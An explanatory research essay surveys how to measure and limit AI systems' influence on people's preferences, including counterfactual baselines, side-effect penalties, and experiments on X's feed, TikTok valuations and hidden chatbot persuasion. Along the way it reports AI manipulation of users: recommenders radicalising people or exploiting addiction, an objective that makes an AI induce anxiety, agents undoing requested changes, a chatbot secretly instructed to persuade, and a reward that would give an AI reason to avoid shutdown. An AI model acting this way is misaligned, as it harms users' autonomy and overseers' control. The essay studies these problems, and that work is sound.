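The constraint can also rule out influence that a person later welcomes. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into a workout, but once she is exercising, she is glad it did. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, so the constraint forbids the nudge just as it forbids the conspiracy content. It would also stop Charlie's therapy chatbot from changing his mind any sooner than he would have changed it alone. A developer could instead allow small departures by using caps like Kanwal and Tran's.

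Carroll and colleagues' own proposal allows influence if every version of the person would accept it. A policy is unambiguously desirable if, for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach,

E[ Σₜ rₜ(θ) | policy ] ≥ E[ Σₜ rₜ(θ) | inaction ].

Inaction always passes this test. To avoid settling for it needlessly, the ParetoUD objective also requires Pareto efficiency: no other policy that passes the test may be at least as good by every reward function and better by at least one.

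Showing Bob conspiracy content just once in three steps lowers the natural Bob's total from 30 to −100 + 10 + 10 = −80, so the natural Bob vetoes it. The unhappy Derek vetoes poetry. The best policies, for people who start in their natural state, are these:

| Objective | Bob | Derek | The reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Convert him | Leave him alone | News until the last step |
| Initial reward | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
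| Natural-shifts reward | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

ParetoUD is less restrictive than the constraint, as the case of Taylor shows. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI could persuade Taylor to choose either, and every version of Taylor, including the undecided one, thinks staying undecided is the worst outcome. ParetoUD lets the AI argue for one of the careers, while the constraint would leave Taylor undecided.

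Unlike the real-time reward, ParetoUD also never adds one self's scores to another's. Adding them can favour an option that all of a person's selves consider worse. Suppose someone in her natural state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and after influence she scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points, but the real-time reward still favours influencing her because her influenced self scores both options higher.

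The vetoes also cause a problem, because every self that any policy could bring about has one, including selves that only an abusive AI would create. If the AI could persuade Taylor to despise all paid work, that version of Taylor would rather stay stuck and would veto both careers, even though the AI has no plan to create it. A more capable AI can bring about more kinds of selves, so this rule may permit it fewer ways to help.

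Unanimity also does not guarantee that the person will be happier with the result. In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, which gives him a score of −1. He always drinks one unit less than his target. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. By his original preferences, this is an improvement, because he drinks the two units he wanted. By his anxious preferences, drinking two is also better than drinking one, given that he is anxious either way. Under ParetoUD, the AI therefore makes him anxious, and his score by the preferences he has at the time falls from −1 to −5.

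### Removing the incentive without removing the influence

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt had arrived at a formula much like the natural-shifts reward. They were asking how to stop an AI from using people's preferences as a means to its own reward, and they wanted to avoid "the unenviable task of writing down which user-preferences are desirable".

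They call a part of the world delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if designers find it hard to say which of its possible conditions are good, and manipulable if deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The method separates this delicate state from everything else and rewards the AI only for effects that don't pass through it:

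1. The designer chooses a default action or policy.
2. The designer forecasts how the delicate state would develop under that default. This forecast is the imputed natural distribution.
3. For each action the AI might take, a simulation lets the rest of the world respond to the action but calculates the reward as though the delicate state had followed the forecast.
4. The AI learns to choose the action with the highest reward calculated in this way.

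This is a path-specific objective, because it counts only some of the causal paths from action to reward.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the path-specific objective with an AI trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The AI gets a reward of 1 for taking the long way and 10 for taking the short way, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary AI pushes the person into the river to earn the 10. Under the path-specific objective, the designer calculates the reward as though the person were still on the path. Pushing the person then gains nothing, so the AI takes the long way.

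But if the person falls into the river by accident, the AI takes the short way and collects the 10. Farquhar and colleagues present this as a strength, because the AI adapts to changes it didn't set out to cause. The objective, though, gives it no reason to pull the person out. A recommender built this way would have no reason to get someone hooked on gambling, but once she was hooked, it might fill her feed with casino videos.

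Removing an AI's incentive to change the delicate state also doesn't guarantee that the state will stay unchanged. Derek's assistant encourages him because life as a poet scores well by his ambition, and his misery is a side effect that its objective leaves out. The assistant has no incentive to control his preferences by Farquhar and colleagues' definition, but it does have an influence incentive by Carroll and colleagues' definition, since every optimal policy changes those preferences.

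The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart if you press the right spots but survives clumsy handling. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because people already withstand pressure from many directions. But they also give a counterexample in which the content a user finds most interesting, given her present world-view, is also the content that would radicalise her. A recommender that only looks for interesting content would then radicalise her, even though it has no incentive to do so. Proving that a state is stable looks very hard, although one such case is enough to show that it is unstable.

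Their own simulation turned out to be unstable. It has ten types of user and ten types of article, and users become more interested in whatever they see. Compared with ordinary training, path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. This held whether the forecast came from a random recommender, a simple rule about how tastes evolve, or the assumption that tastes stay fixed. But preferences still drifted, and even completely random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so in this simulation good predictions speed up the drift whatever the system's incentives. Carroll and colleagues cite this result as a reason for their broader definition.

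The method still requires a value judgment about what counts as delicate. In the simulation, users' preferences counted as delicate but their loyalty to the platform did not, on the grounds that a recommender may fairly earn loyalty through good service. Anyone worried about compulsive use would probably count loyalty as delicate too.

### Why experiments can't fully estimate the objective

A company can use a randomised trial to estimate a path-specific objective for effects that take a single step. Farquhar and colleagues point out that for effects that take more steps, a theorem of causal inference rules this out unless the company makes further assumptions.

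Suppose an app shows a viewer the first episode of a cookery series. The next day she is more likely to click on episode two, both because she is partway through the story and because she has begun to like cookery programmes. The objective should count the first effect and leave out the second. To separate them, the company needs to know what she would click on if she had watched the episode but kept the tastes she would have had without it. A trial can compare viewers who saw the episode with viewers who didn't, but it can't produce this combination, because watching the episode is part of what shapes a viewer's tastes.

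In a simulation, the developer can set the viewer's tastes by hand and rerun the next day, but the estimate is only as accurate as the simulated viewer. The developer must also know which parts of the world affect which others and be able to observe at least part of the delicate state, which is difficult when that state is something like a belief.

### Assistants that hold people to their past values

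Given these difficulties, a developer might prefer to record what people want and have the AI respect the record. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate a society in which everyone has a personal assistant that does something like this. Each of 1,000 users has values V, a list of 60 numbers. The assistant keeps an estimate of them, M. The surroundings are represented by E, the values that currently work best there. At each step the program updates both parties:

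M ← M + λ(V − M)

V ← V + α(M − V) + w(E − V) + social influence + small random changes

λ sets how fast the assistant updates its estimate, α sets how strongly it pulls on the user, and w sets how fast the user learns from her surroundings. Because M is a running average of the user's past values, it lags behind whenever her values change, and the term α(M − V) pulls them back towards it.

Tomašev and colleagues solve the equations for a single user whose surroundings change at a steady speed v. She ends up trailing them by a distance of

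v(α + λ) / (λw).

With the default values λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, a user with no assistant trails by 20v. An assistant with a pull of α = 0.1 doubles that to 40v, and one with α = 0.5 raises it to 120v. The assistant makes her change less than she would have without it, so the natural-shift standard detects the problem, but a comparison with her starting values would miss it.

She also gets no warning. In the model, people stop using an assistant that misrepresents their values, but the distance between the user's values and her assistant's estimate of them is v/λ, however strong the pull. The estimate seems as accurate as ever to her while both it and her values fall further behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

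Tomašev and colleagues also tested a sudden change in the surroundings. Users with weakly pulling assistants (α = 0.1) recovered quickly. Those with strongly pulling assistants (α = 0.5) were still far behind when the run ended 120 steps later, and still used their assistants heavily. The equations imply that these users recover very slowly, although the researchers describe them as trapped. If the surroundings don't change again, the gap always closes in the end. At the default speeds, it eventually halves about every 14 steps with no assistant, every 31 steps at α = 0.1 and every 89 steps at α = 0.5.

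The delay can spread to society if the surroundings depend partly on what people value, as laws and institutions do. In one version of the model, the surroundings move towards the population's average values at a speed κ, while outside forces such as new technology push them along. If κ equals w, society changes at half the speed of the outside push when nobody has an assistant, and at a third of the push's speed with assistants at the default settings.

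In the simulation, updating the assistant's estimate faster reduces the delay. Weakening the assistant's influence whenever the user's values lag behind her surroundings also reduces it, but the assistant would need a way to determine which values suit those surroundings. In the simulation, the programmers specify those values.

The results show how lock-in would develop if assistants pulled people towards their past values, but not whether real assistants do so, because Tomašev and colleagues wrote the pull into the equations. They also assumed that the surroundings always change in the right direction, though they acknowledge that a firmer hold on past values might protect people from a harmful shift, such as one that erodes human rights. The simulation would count that protection as a loss.

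## Which world without the AI counts as the baseline

"Without the AI" can mean several things, and the AI's estimated effect on someone's preferences can differ a lot depending on which is meant. Suppose someone wants to know how a year of using a recipe app has affected a woman's taste in food. They could compare her taste now with her taste a year ago, with what it would be now if she had never installed the app, or with what it would be next month if the app stopped working tonight. They would also have to decide what replaces the app, such as a cookbook or a rival app, and whether her friends lose it too.

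### Three baselines from research on side effects

Researchers who study side effects ran into this problem with simulated robots. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty for disturbing other things from the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward − β × d

Here d is the distance between the current state of the world and a baseline state, and β sets how heavily the penalty counts. They compare three baselines:

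- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the AI began.
- **Inaction from the start:** the world as it would be now if the AI had done nothing since it began.
- **Inaction from the last step:** the world as it would be now if the AI had done everything it did up to the last step, and then nothing.

The starting state is a poor baseline when things change on their own. In one of the simulations, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once he eats it, the world can't return to its starting state, so an AI that loses points for this takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. Both inaction baselines avoid it, because the customer would have eaten the sushi if the AI had done nothing.

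Using inaction from the start as the baseline causes a different problem, called offsetting. In another simulation, a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the AI earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the AI had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The AI therefore scores best by lifting the vase off, collecting the reward, and then putting the vase back on the belt to break.

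If the baseline is inaction from the last step, the AI incurs a penalty only once, when it lifts the vase off the belt. After that, the vase would stay safely beside the belt even if the AI did nothing, so the AI gains nothing by putting it back on the belt.

### The same baselines applied to a person

To see what these faults mean for preferences, suppose Maya asks a recipe app to help her like vegetables. Her liking starts at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Her sister often cooks for her, which alone would raise it by a point a month. The app earns a single reward when Maya reaches 8. It gets her to 5 after one month and 8 after two, then does nothing in the third month, when her sister's cooking takes her to 9. The table shows each baseline, with Maya's distance from it in brackets.

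| Month | Maya's liking | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Inaction from the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 (3) | 3 (2) | 3 (2) |
| 2 | 8 | 2 (6) | 4 (4) | 6 (2) |
| 3 | 9 | 2 (7) | 5 (4) | 9 (0) |

A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), tests for interference by removing the task reward and checking whether any behaviour scores better than following the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. If the app did nothing, Maya's liking would go to 3, 4 and 5, and the distances from her starting state would add up to 6. If the app kept her at 2, they would add up to 0. So with the starting state as the baseline, the app scores better by working against her sister's cooking, perhaps by suggesting burgers whenever she visits, and this causes lock-in.

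If the baseline is inaction from the start, doing nothing gives a distance of 0, and the app can't do better than that. The 2020 paper proves that, in a world without chance, its own method, which uses this baseline, creates no incentive to interfere. But people's tastes do depend on chance, and the result can then fail for some ways of measuring distance. Suppose Maya, left alone, is equally likely to end up at 2, 4 or 6, and the app's penalty is the average distance between where she ends up and those three points. The penalty averages about 1.8 if the app does nothing and about 1.3 if it steers her to 4, so the app would gain by making her more average than she would have been. The constrained objective in the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues removes this incentive by comparing the whole spread of outcomes.

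Offsetting appears in the third month, after the app has collected its reward. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the app loses 4 points by leaving Maya alone. It loses nothing if it puts her off vegetables until her liking falls to 5, so it scores higher by undoing the change it was asked to make.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that this pressure applies regardless of the harm a reversal might do. They think the harm is worse for old changes, because people may have made decisions that depend on them. By the time the app tries to reverse Maya's change, she may have planted a vegetable garden or moved in with a vegetarian.

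Sometimes, however, an AI ought to undo what it did. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, distinguish the result of a task from the means to it. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, but it shouldn't return the shopping. Similarly, if the app had made Maya anxious about vitamins to get her to eat vegetables, it should relieve the anxiety and leave her new taste alone. With inaction from the start as the baseline, the app has a reason to reverse both changes, while with inaction from the last step it has no reason to reverse either. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

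Comparing against inaction from the last step also misses slow effects. Suppose the app gets Maya to join a food forum, whose members gradually persuade her to give up cooked food. After she has joined, the change would happen even if the app did nothing more, so the distance measured each month is zero. Researchers deal with this by forecasting the future twice when the AI acts, once with the action and once without it, and penalizing the AI for the difference, which would include the forum's effect on Maya.

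But *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting on LessWrong as Vika, 2020) shows that the AI then gets the same penalty whether or not it later prevents the harm. The post's example is a car that has to accelerate to reach its destination and will hit a pedestrian at a red light unless it brakes. The AI is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default, and braking is a departure from it. Similarly, the recipe app would gain nothing by warning Maya about the forum, and might even lose points for it.

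Krakovna prefers inaction from the start as the baseline, with the AI rewarded for as long as the result lasts. If β is 1, a reward of 5 for every month that Maya stays at 8 or above would outweigh the penalty of 4, so the app would leave her taste alone. Lindner and colleagues object that such a reward may also be high enough to make the AI ignore other harm, and that it gives the AI a reason to avoid being shut down. When the result is a preference, the app would also gain by stopping Maya from later going off vegetables for reasons of her own.

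Krakovna's alternative is to restart the baseline whenever the AI earns a reward. After the second month, Maya's baseline would start again from 8, and the app would have no reason to push her back. But Krakovna assumes that rewards are rare. A recommender that earns a reward with every click would restart its baseline each time, which is close to using inaction from the last step as the baseline.

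All of this depends on knowing what counts as doing nothing. As Lindner and colleagues note, an AI that does nothing while driving on a motorway will crash. A companion chatbot that goes silent halfway through a conversation with a grieving man isn't a neutral baseline either. They also note that an AI that is present but idle can have effects that an undeployed AI can't. Maya might never learn to cook because she knows the app is on her phone, even if she doesn't open it. Carroll and colleagues sensibly suggest being more cautious about influence wherever inaction is especially hard to define, but an auditor following this advice still wouldn't know which number to use.

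### What to put in the AI's place

People who stop using an AI do something else with their time, so a real comparison has to specify what replaces it. Kanwal and Tran's position implies that no replacement will be neutral. They argue that people form preferences by interacting with their surroundings, and that any system that structures this interaction makes some actions easier and others harder.

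Even the random feed in the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues draws on a catalogue that recommenders have influenced. *Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) reports that when Facebook made sensational posts about health and politics less visible, some publishers posted more sensational stories about crime. A user shown a random sample of posts would then have seen more about crime, and might have become more interested in it, because of Facebook's algorithm, even though it wasn't choosing her posts.

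A chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, also influences what users see, though it seems closer to having no algorithm. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) explain in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?* that it favours accounts that post often, has no defence against spam, and can contain more posts that come close to breaking the rules. A user may come to care about whatever matters to the people she follows who post most often. On Facebook, somebody also has to decide whether the feed includes posts from groups or posts that friends have commented on. On YouTube or Spotify, a list of every new upload would be useless.

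For an educational AI, Kanwal and Tran's suggestion of a human tutor makes more sense, since the student might otherwise have had one. But good tutors try to change what their students care about. A history tutor who fails to interest a bored student in history has partly failed. If we use a tutor as the baseline, we accept the changes the tutor would have made and count only the AI's departures from them. We also have to choose which tutor, because an excellent one, an average one and the one the student's family could afford would have different effects. Many students would have had no tutor at all.

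The easiest baseline is often a rival AI or an earlier version of the same one, and it suits a developer deciding which version to release. But this comparison misses influences that both systems share. If two chatbots flatter users equally, comparing them will show no difference. Small changes can also add up. If a company allows each new version to move users by up to 3 points from where the previous version left them, ten versions could move them by 30 points without any version breaking the limit.

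Researchers can also use bots to estimate what users would have watched without recommendations, as Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) do in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. This helps separate the algorithm's effect on viewing from the user's own choices. Because bots have no tastes that could change, the method can't directly show what users would have come to like without recommendations.

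### When a rival would have done the same

Sam is 15, and a video app has given him a taste for gambling. Without it, he would have used a rival app. His interest in gambling is 7 out of 10 with the first app, would have been 7 with the rival, and would have been 1 with neither. If we remove only the first app, his interest stays at 7, so the app's measured effect is zero. If the rival would have taken him to 8, the measured effect is −1, and the company could claim that its app had protected him.

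Philosophers know this problem from the counterfactual account of harm, which holds that an event harms someone if he would have been better off without it. The account is simple and gives the right answer in most cases, but it has trouble when one harmful act pre-empts another, which is called the pre-emption problem. Suppose a man drinks poisoned coffee and dies, while a second poisoner was standing by with a dose that would have killed him at the same moment. The man would have been no better off without the first poisoner, so the account implies that the first poisoner didn't harm him, which is very hard to believe.

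One reply is that zero is the correct answer to a narrower question. A regulator who can ban only the first app needs to know that the ban won't help Sam. But zero is misleading as evidence that the app did nothing to him. To judge that, we should look at what actually changed him, which was the videos he watched on the first app. Just as the second poisoner's plans don't make the first one innocent, the rival's plans don't change which videos Sam watched.

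Tracing the cause identifies the app responsible, but we still need a baseline to say how much it changed Sam. The natural choice is the world with neither app, which gives an effect of 6. But then we have to decide how much else to remove. If Sam's cousin would have taught him to bet anyway, we could remove the cousin too, but each influence we remove makes the baseline less like any life Sam might have had.

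Another option is to divide the effect using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each app adds over every order in which the apps could have arrived. Each app adds 6 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so each gets a share of 3. This avoids the absurd result that neither app caused anything, and it would be reasonable if Sam had used both apps equally. But it assigns half the effect to the rival, which Sam never used.

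### Removing it from one person or from everyone

If Sam quits a short-video app and nobody else does, his classmates will still quote its jokes and talk about its stars. Suppose his liking for short videos is 2, plus 3 if he uses the app, plus 4 times the share of his classmates who use it. When everyone uses it, his liking is 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. If only Sam quits, it falls to 6. If nobody had the app, it would be 2. The app therefore raises his liking by 3 points when the baseline is individual absence and by 7 when it is collective absence.

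These two kinds of absence can even lead to opposite conclusions. A girl who is the only one in her class without a chatbot might feel left out and want to chat with an AI more than she would if she had one. Compared with her, the other pupils would seem to have lost interest in chatbots by using them. But if chatbots didn't exist, none of these pupils would want one, so compared with that world, their interest would seem to have grown.

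Which kind of absence to use depends on who is deciding. Individual absence suits a parent who wonders whether to delete the app from one child's phone, as long as she remembers that the other children will keep it. Collective absence is more relevant to a government considering a ban, but it is much harder to estimate. Field experiments can take some people off a platform, but they can't easily undo what the platform has changed around them.

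An estimate of collective absence also needs a date, because adaptation takes time. Stray and colleagues (2023) note that users in some experiments took three to six months to adapt to a new algorithm. Publishers, politicians and rival companies adapt as well, and it is debatable whether things ever settle down. A month after a ban, people might be bored and miss the app, but five years later they might have new hobbies or use an app that does not exist today.

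The earlier we imagine removing the AI, the less we can say about the world without it. Naiff and Goel give an extreme example, in which someone lifts a finger, the weather changes slightly, and a different child is eventually conceived. They conclude that a measure of impact should count only effects that someone could have predicted. That leaves a good deal to measure for one person over a few weeks, but for a society that had never had recommender systems, it may leave only broad tendencies, such as how much time people spent looking at screens.

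### When nobody is untouched

Observing people who don't use AI would be a simpler way to learn what people are like without it, but this gets harder as AI spreads. The last non-users will probably be unusual in other ways, such as being very old, very poor or strongly opposed to AI, and their preferences may differ from everyone else's for those reasons. They will also live among users, read articles that AI helped to write and perhaps buy products that AI helped to advertise.

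A platform can deliberately keep a control group. When Twitter introduced its algorithmic timeline in 2016, it left 1% of users on the chronological one. But the 2023 article explains that a new algorithm can still change what users in such a group see and do, because they interact with everyone else. Someone with a chronological feed would still read posts by people who had learned what the algorithm spreads. Stray and colleagues suggest introducing an algorithm in one country at a time, which keeps most users and their friends in the same group. But countries differ in many other ways, and videos and ideas cross borders.

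Researchers could also use surveys from before the AI arrived, taking the starting state of a whole society as the baseline. They would then attribute to AI the effects of everything else that has changed people since, including wars, recessions and new laws. If a government tried to return people's preferences to that baseline, it would be interfering much as the robot did with the sushi.

The problem is worst for people who grow up with AI. We can at least ask Maya what she liked before she installed the recipe app. A child who has talked to an AI tutor since she was three has no such earlier preferences. To say what she would have wanted without AI, we would have to imagine a different childhood, with different stories, games and perhaps different friends. We might be able to estimate how such childhoods usually turn out, but that would tell us very little about what this child would have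 wanted.

### Choosing a baseline by convention, or using several

Comparison can still be useful if people choose the baseline by convention, as they do for many measurements. Climate scientists usually measure global warming from the average for 1850–1900, although people were already burning a lot of coal by then. Regulators could likewise agree to compare every video app with, say, a chronological feed of the accounts a user follows. Companies could then no longer pick whichever baseline made their product look best, and results from different years would be easier to compare.

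But a convention matters more for preferences than for temperature. If climate scientists chose a different starting period, every year's warming would shift by the same amount, and the hottest year would still be the hottest. With preferences, a different baseline can change which app seems to have more influence. Suppose one app leaves people's interest in politics at 6 and another leaves it at 3. If the baseline is 2, the first app is 4 points away and the second is 1 point away. If the baseline is 7, the distances are 1 and 4, so the first app now seems to have less influence. People could therefore agree on a baseline that ranks the apps in the wrong order.

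The articles by Stray and colleagues are about amplification, or how widely an algorithm spreads a post, but their advice applies here too. The researchers say that no baseline is universally correct or neutral, that studies should state exactly which one they used, and that comparing several algorithms is probably more useful. Carroll and colleagues combined two baselines in their 2022 paper, which they describe as "hedging our bets", but in an audit it would be better to report the results for each baseline separately.

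For example, in Maya's third month, her distances from the three baselines were 7, 4 and 0. Their average, 3.7, isn't useful, but each distance is. She has moved 7 points since she installed the app and is 4 points from where she would have been without it. The 3-point difference is due to her sister. The third distance is 0 because the app did not change her taste in the last month. For Sam, an auditor could report an effect of 0 if only his app disappeared and 6 if the rival disappeared too.

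If an app looks bad against every reasonable baseline, nobody needs to decide which baseline is right. When the results differ between baselines, it helps to ask what someone could actually do. Sam's parents can delete one app or several, his app's developer can bring back last year's version, and a government can restrict all such apps for everyone his age. Each of these choices has its own baseline. Asking what someone could do doesn't settle who is to blame for what has already happened to Sam, or whether the course he would have followed without the apps deserves any respect.

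A range of results is also only as reliable as the list of baselines used to produce it. A company could bring the low end down to zero by including a rival product as bad as its own. Someone other than the company should therefore choose the baselines and publish the list before the results come in.

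## What experiments with and without an algorithm can show

An experiment can measure a baseline in real people instead of forecasting it. Researchers randomly assign users to the algorithm or a substitute, then compare the two groups' preferences weeks later. Because assignment is random, a clear difference between large groups is probably due to the algorithm. But that difference shows only the algorithm's effect relative to that substitute, on people whose preferences algorithms may already have changed.

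### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of the social network X (formerly Twitter) could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts only from the accounts they followed. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some of them and added posts from other accounts. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They worked without X's cooperation, and 4,965 people completed the study.

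About a quarter of these people had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and the rest the algorithmic one. The study therefore contains two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off. The columns show each group's feed before the study and the feed it was given:

| Outcome | Chronological, kept it | Chronological, given algorithm | Algorithm, kept it | Algorithm, given chronological |
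|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7) more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It also made them 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The true effects could be tiny or nearly twice as large as these estimates.

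The change in how people ranked policy areas is better evidence of an induced preference shift than the change in their views of the Trump investigations, which depend more on beliefs about what Trump did and what the law allows. Even the rankings may have changed because of new beliefs, since someone who reads more posts about crime may come to think there is more of it.

The algorithm had no detectable effect on partisanship or affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. An auditor who had asked only about parties would have concluded that the algorithm had no effect.

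Switching the algorithm off changed very little. If it had reversed the effect of switching it on, the figure for Republican priorities would have fallen by about 4.7 points. Instead it rose by 0.9, with a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 3, calculated from the published p-value. The experiment was therefore large enough to detect a full reversal but did not find one.

This helps explain an older result from the 2020 US election, when academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. As Gauthier and colleagues recount, those users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. The Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off, and on X that test would have missed the algorithm's effect. The result is therefore weaker evidence that feed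 algorithms have little political influence than many readers took it to be. We still can't infer that Facebook's algorithm changed people's politics, because the platforms and years differ.

### How the algorithm persists in the chronological feed

The accounts people follow help explain the asymmetry. Users who got the algorithm started following some of the conservative activists it showed them. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so those activists' posts keep appearing after the algorithm is turned off.

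Gauthier and colleagues checked this by comparing the chronological feeds that people saw, or would have seen, at the end of the study. Among people who started on the chronological feed, seven weeks with the algorithm raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds by 9 percentage points, a 60% increase.

This is a problem for using a chronological feed as the standard baseline. The 60% figure implies that conservative accounts supplied about 15% of the posts in chronological feeds before people used the algorithm, and 24% afterward. If a user's algorithmic feed contains 27%, the algorithm adds only 3 percentage points compared with her current chronological feed, but 12 compared with the feed she would have had if she had never used it. The longer she uses the algorithm, the more it changes the chronological feed that serves as the baseline.

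A regulator could instead use the list of accounts she followed before she got the algorithm. But most people have had the algorithm since they joined, so no such list exists for them. An old list would also leave out accounts she later found through friends.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. Only 599 people ran the browser extension that recorded their feeds at the end. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older and better educated on average, and used X more for news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still contribute to it.

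Experiments in which people leave a platform fit the explanation, since leaving removes the followed accounts as well. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. But leaving Facebook also removes friends' photos, groups and everything else, so the experiment doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect.

### Paying to leave TikTok, and paying for everyone to leave

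A feed experiment changes what one person sees while everyone else continues as before. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked college students how much they valued leaving TikTok and Instagram, both alone and together with other students. Their 2026 policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, reports the average amounts for more than 1,000 students.

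The researchers asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they said they would later pick an amount at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it. TikTok users wanted $55 on average to deactivate if everyone else kept using the app. But they were willing to pay $24 to have every participating student at their university, themselves included, deactivate together. Instagram users wanted $47 to deactivate alone and were willing to pay $6 to have all the participating students deactivate.

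These amounts show how an app can seem valuable to people who wish it didn't exist. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24, and being the only one without it is $55 worse, or −$79. People use TikTok because being the only one without it is worse, but an economist who looked only at the $55 would conclude that TikTok made them better off.

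Users disagreed about the apps' value, with about 60% of TikTok users but only 46% of Instagram users putting a negative value on having the app on campus. The mass deactivation was also partly hypothetical. According to a late draft (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024), it would go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up, and students in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45%. The answers don't seem to reflect a general dislike of apps, since only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without map apps, compared with 57% for TikTok.

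This study measures how people value TikTok, not how TikTok has changed their preferences. A student can want $55 to leave TikTok by herself and pay $24 for everyone to leave without any change in her preferences, because the two questions compare TikTok with different alternatives. Her answers also can't show what she would enjoy if TikTok had never existed, since TikTok may already have changed what she enjoys. But the study does show, with real money at stake, that people can reach opposite conclusions about the same app depending on whether they alone or everyone would leave it.

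### How often people change their answers anyway

People also change their answers when nobody is trying to influence them. *Moral Change or Noise?* measured this by asking people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The descriptions included how many children depended on each patient, how long each had waited and how much each used to drink. Participants made 60 choices in each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session.

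The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice. They did so more often when the patients were hard to compare.

When a study asks people a question once before they use an AI and once afterwards, either answer could differ from the one they usually give. If everyone departs from their usual answer with probability p, independently each time, the two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 11% when p is 6% and 32% when p is 20%. So up to a third of users could seem to have changed their minds even if the AI had no effect.

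How much random switching matters depends on the measure. Suppose 100 people favour one patient and 100 favour the other, and 15 on each side later switch. Average support hasn't moved, so random switching doesn't bias a comparison of averages like the one on X, although it makes small effects harder to detect. But a measure that adds up each person's movement will count all 30 switches as change. To find the AI's contribution, researchers would have to subtract the movement in a group that didn't use it.

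Some of the change may not be random. The study fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and the models matched less closely the further apart the sessions were. Some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or just got tired of making 60 choices at a time. In either case, being asked repeatedly may have changed how they chose, so a control group should answer the same questions as often as the other participants.

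The right allowance for noise will vary by topic. Few people have settled views about who should get a kidney, but their taste in music may be steadier. On the other hand, these 404 people passed every attention check and kept coming back, so they were probably more careful than most.

### Hidden arguments and open ones

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can gradually change people's policy preferences without telling them that it is trying to. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 US voters use it for four weeks to get used to it, then for another eight. During those eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants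 used the ordinary version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The researchers translated the results into votes on a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved votes by 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the effect could easily be zero. One open conversation moved them by 21 points. On a finer scale based on three questions, the hidden persuasion produced a small shift of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

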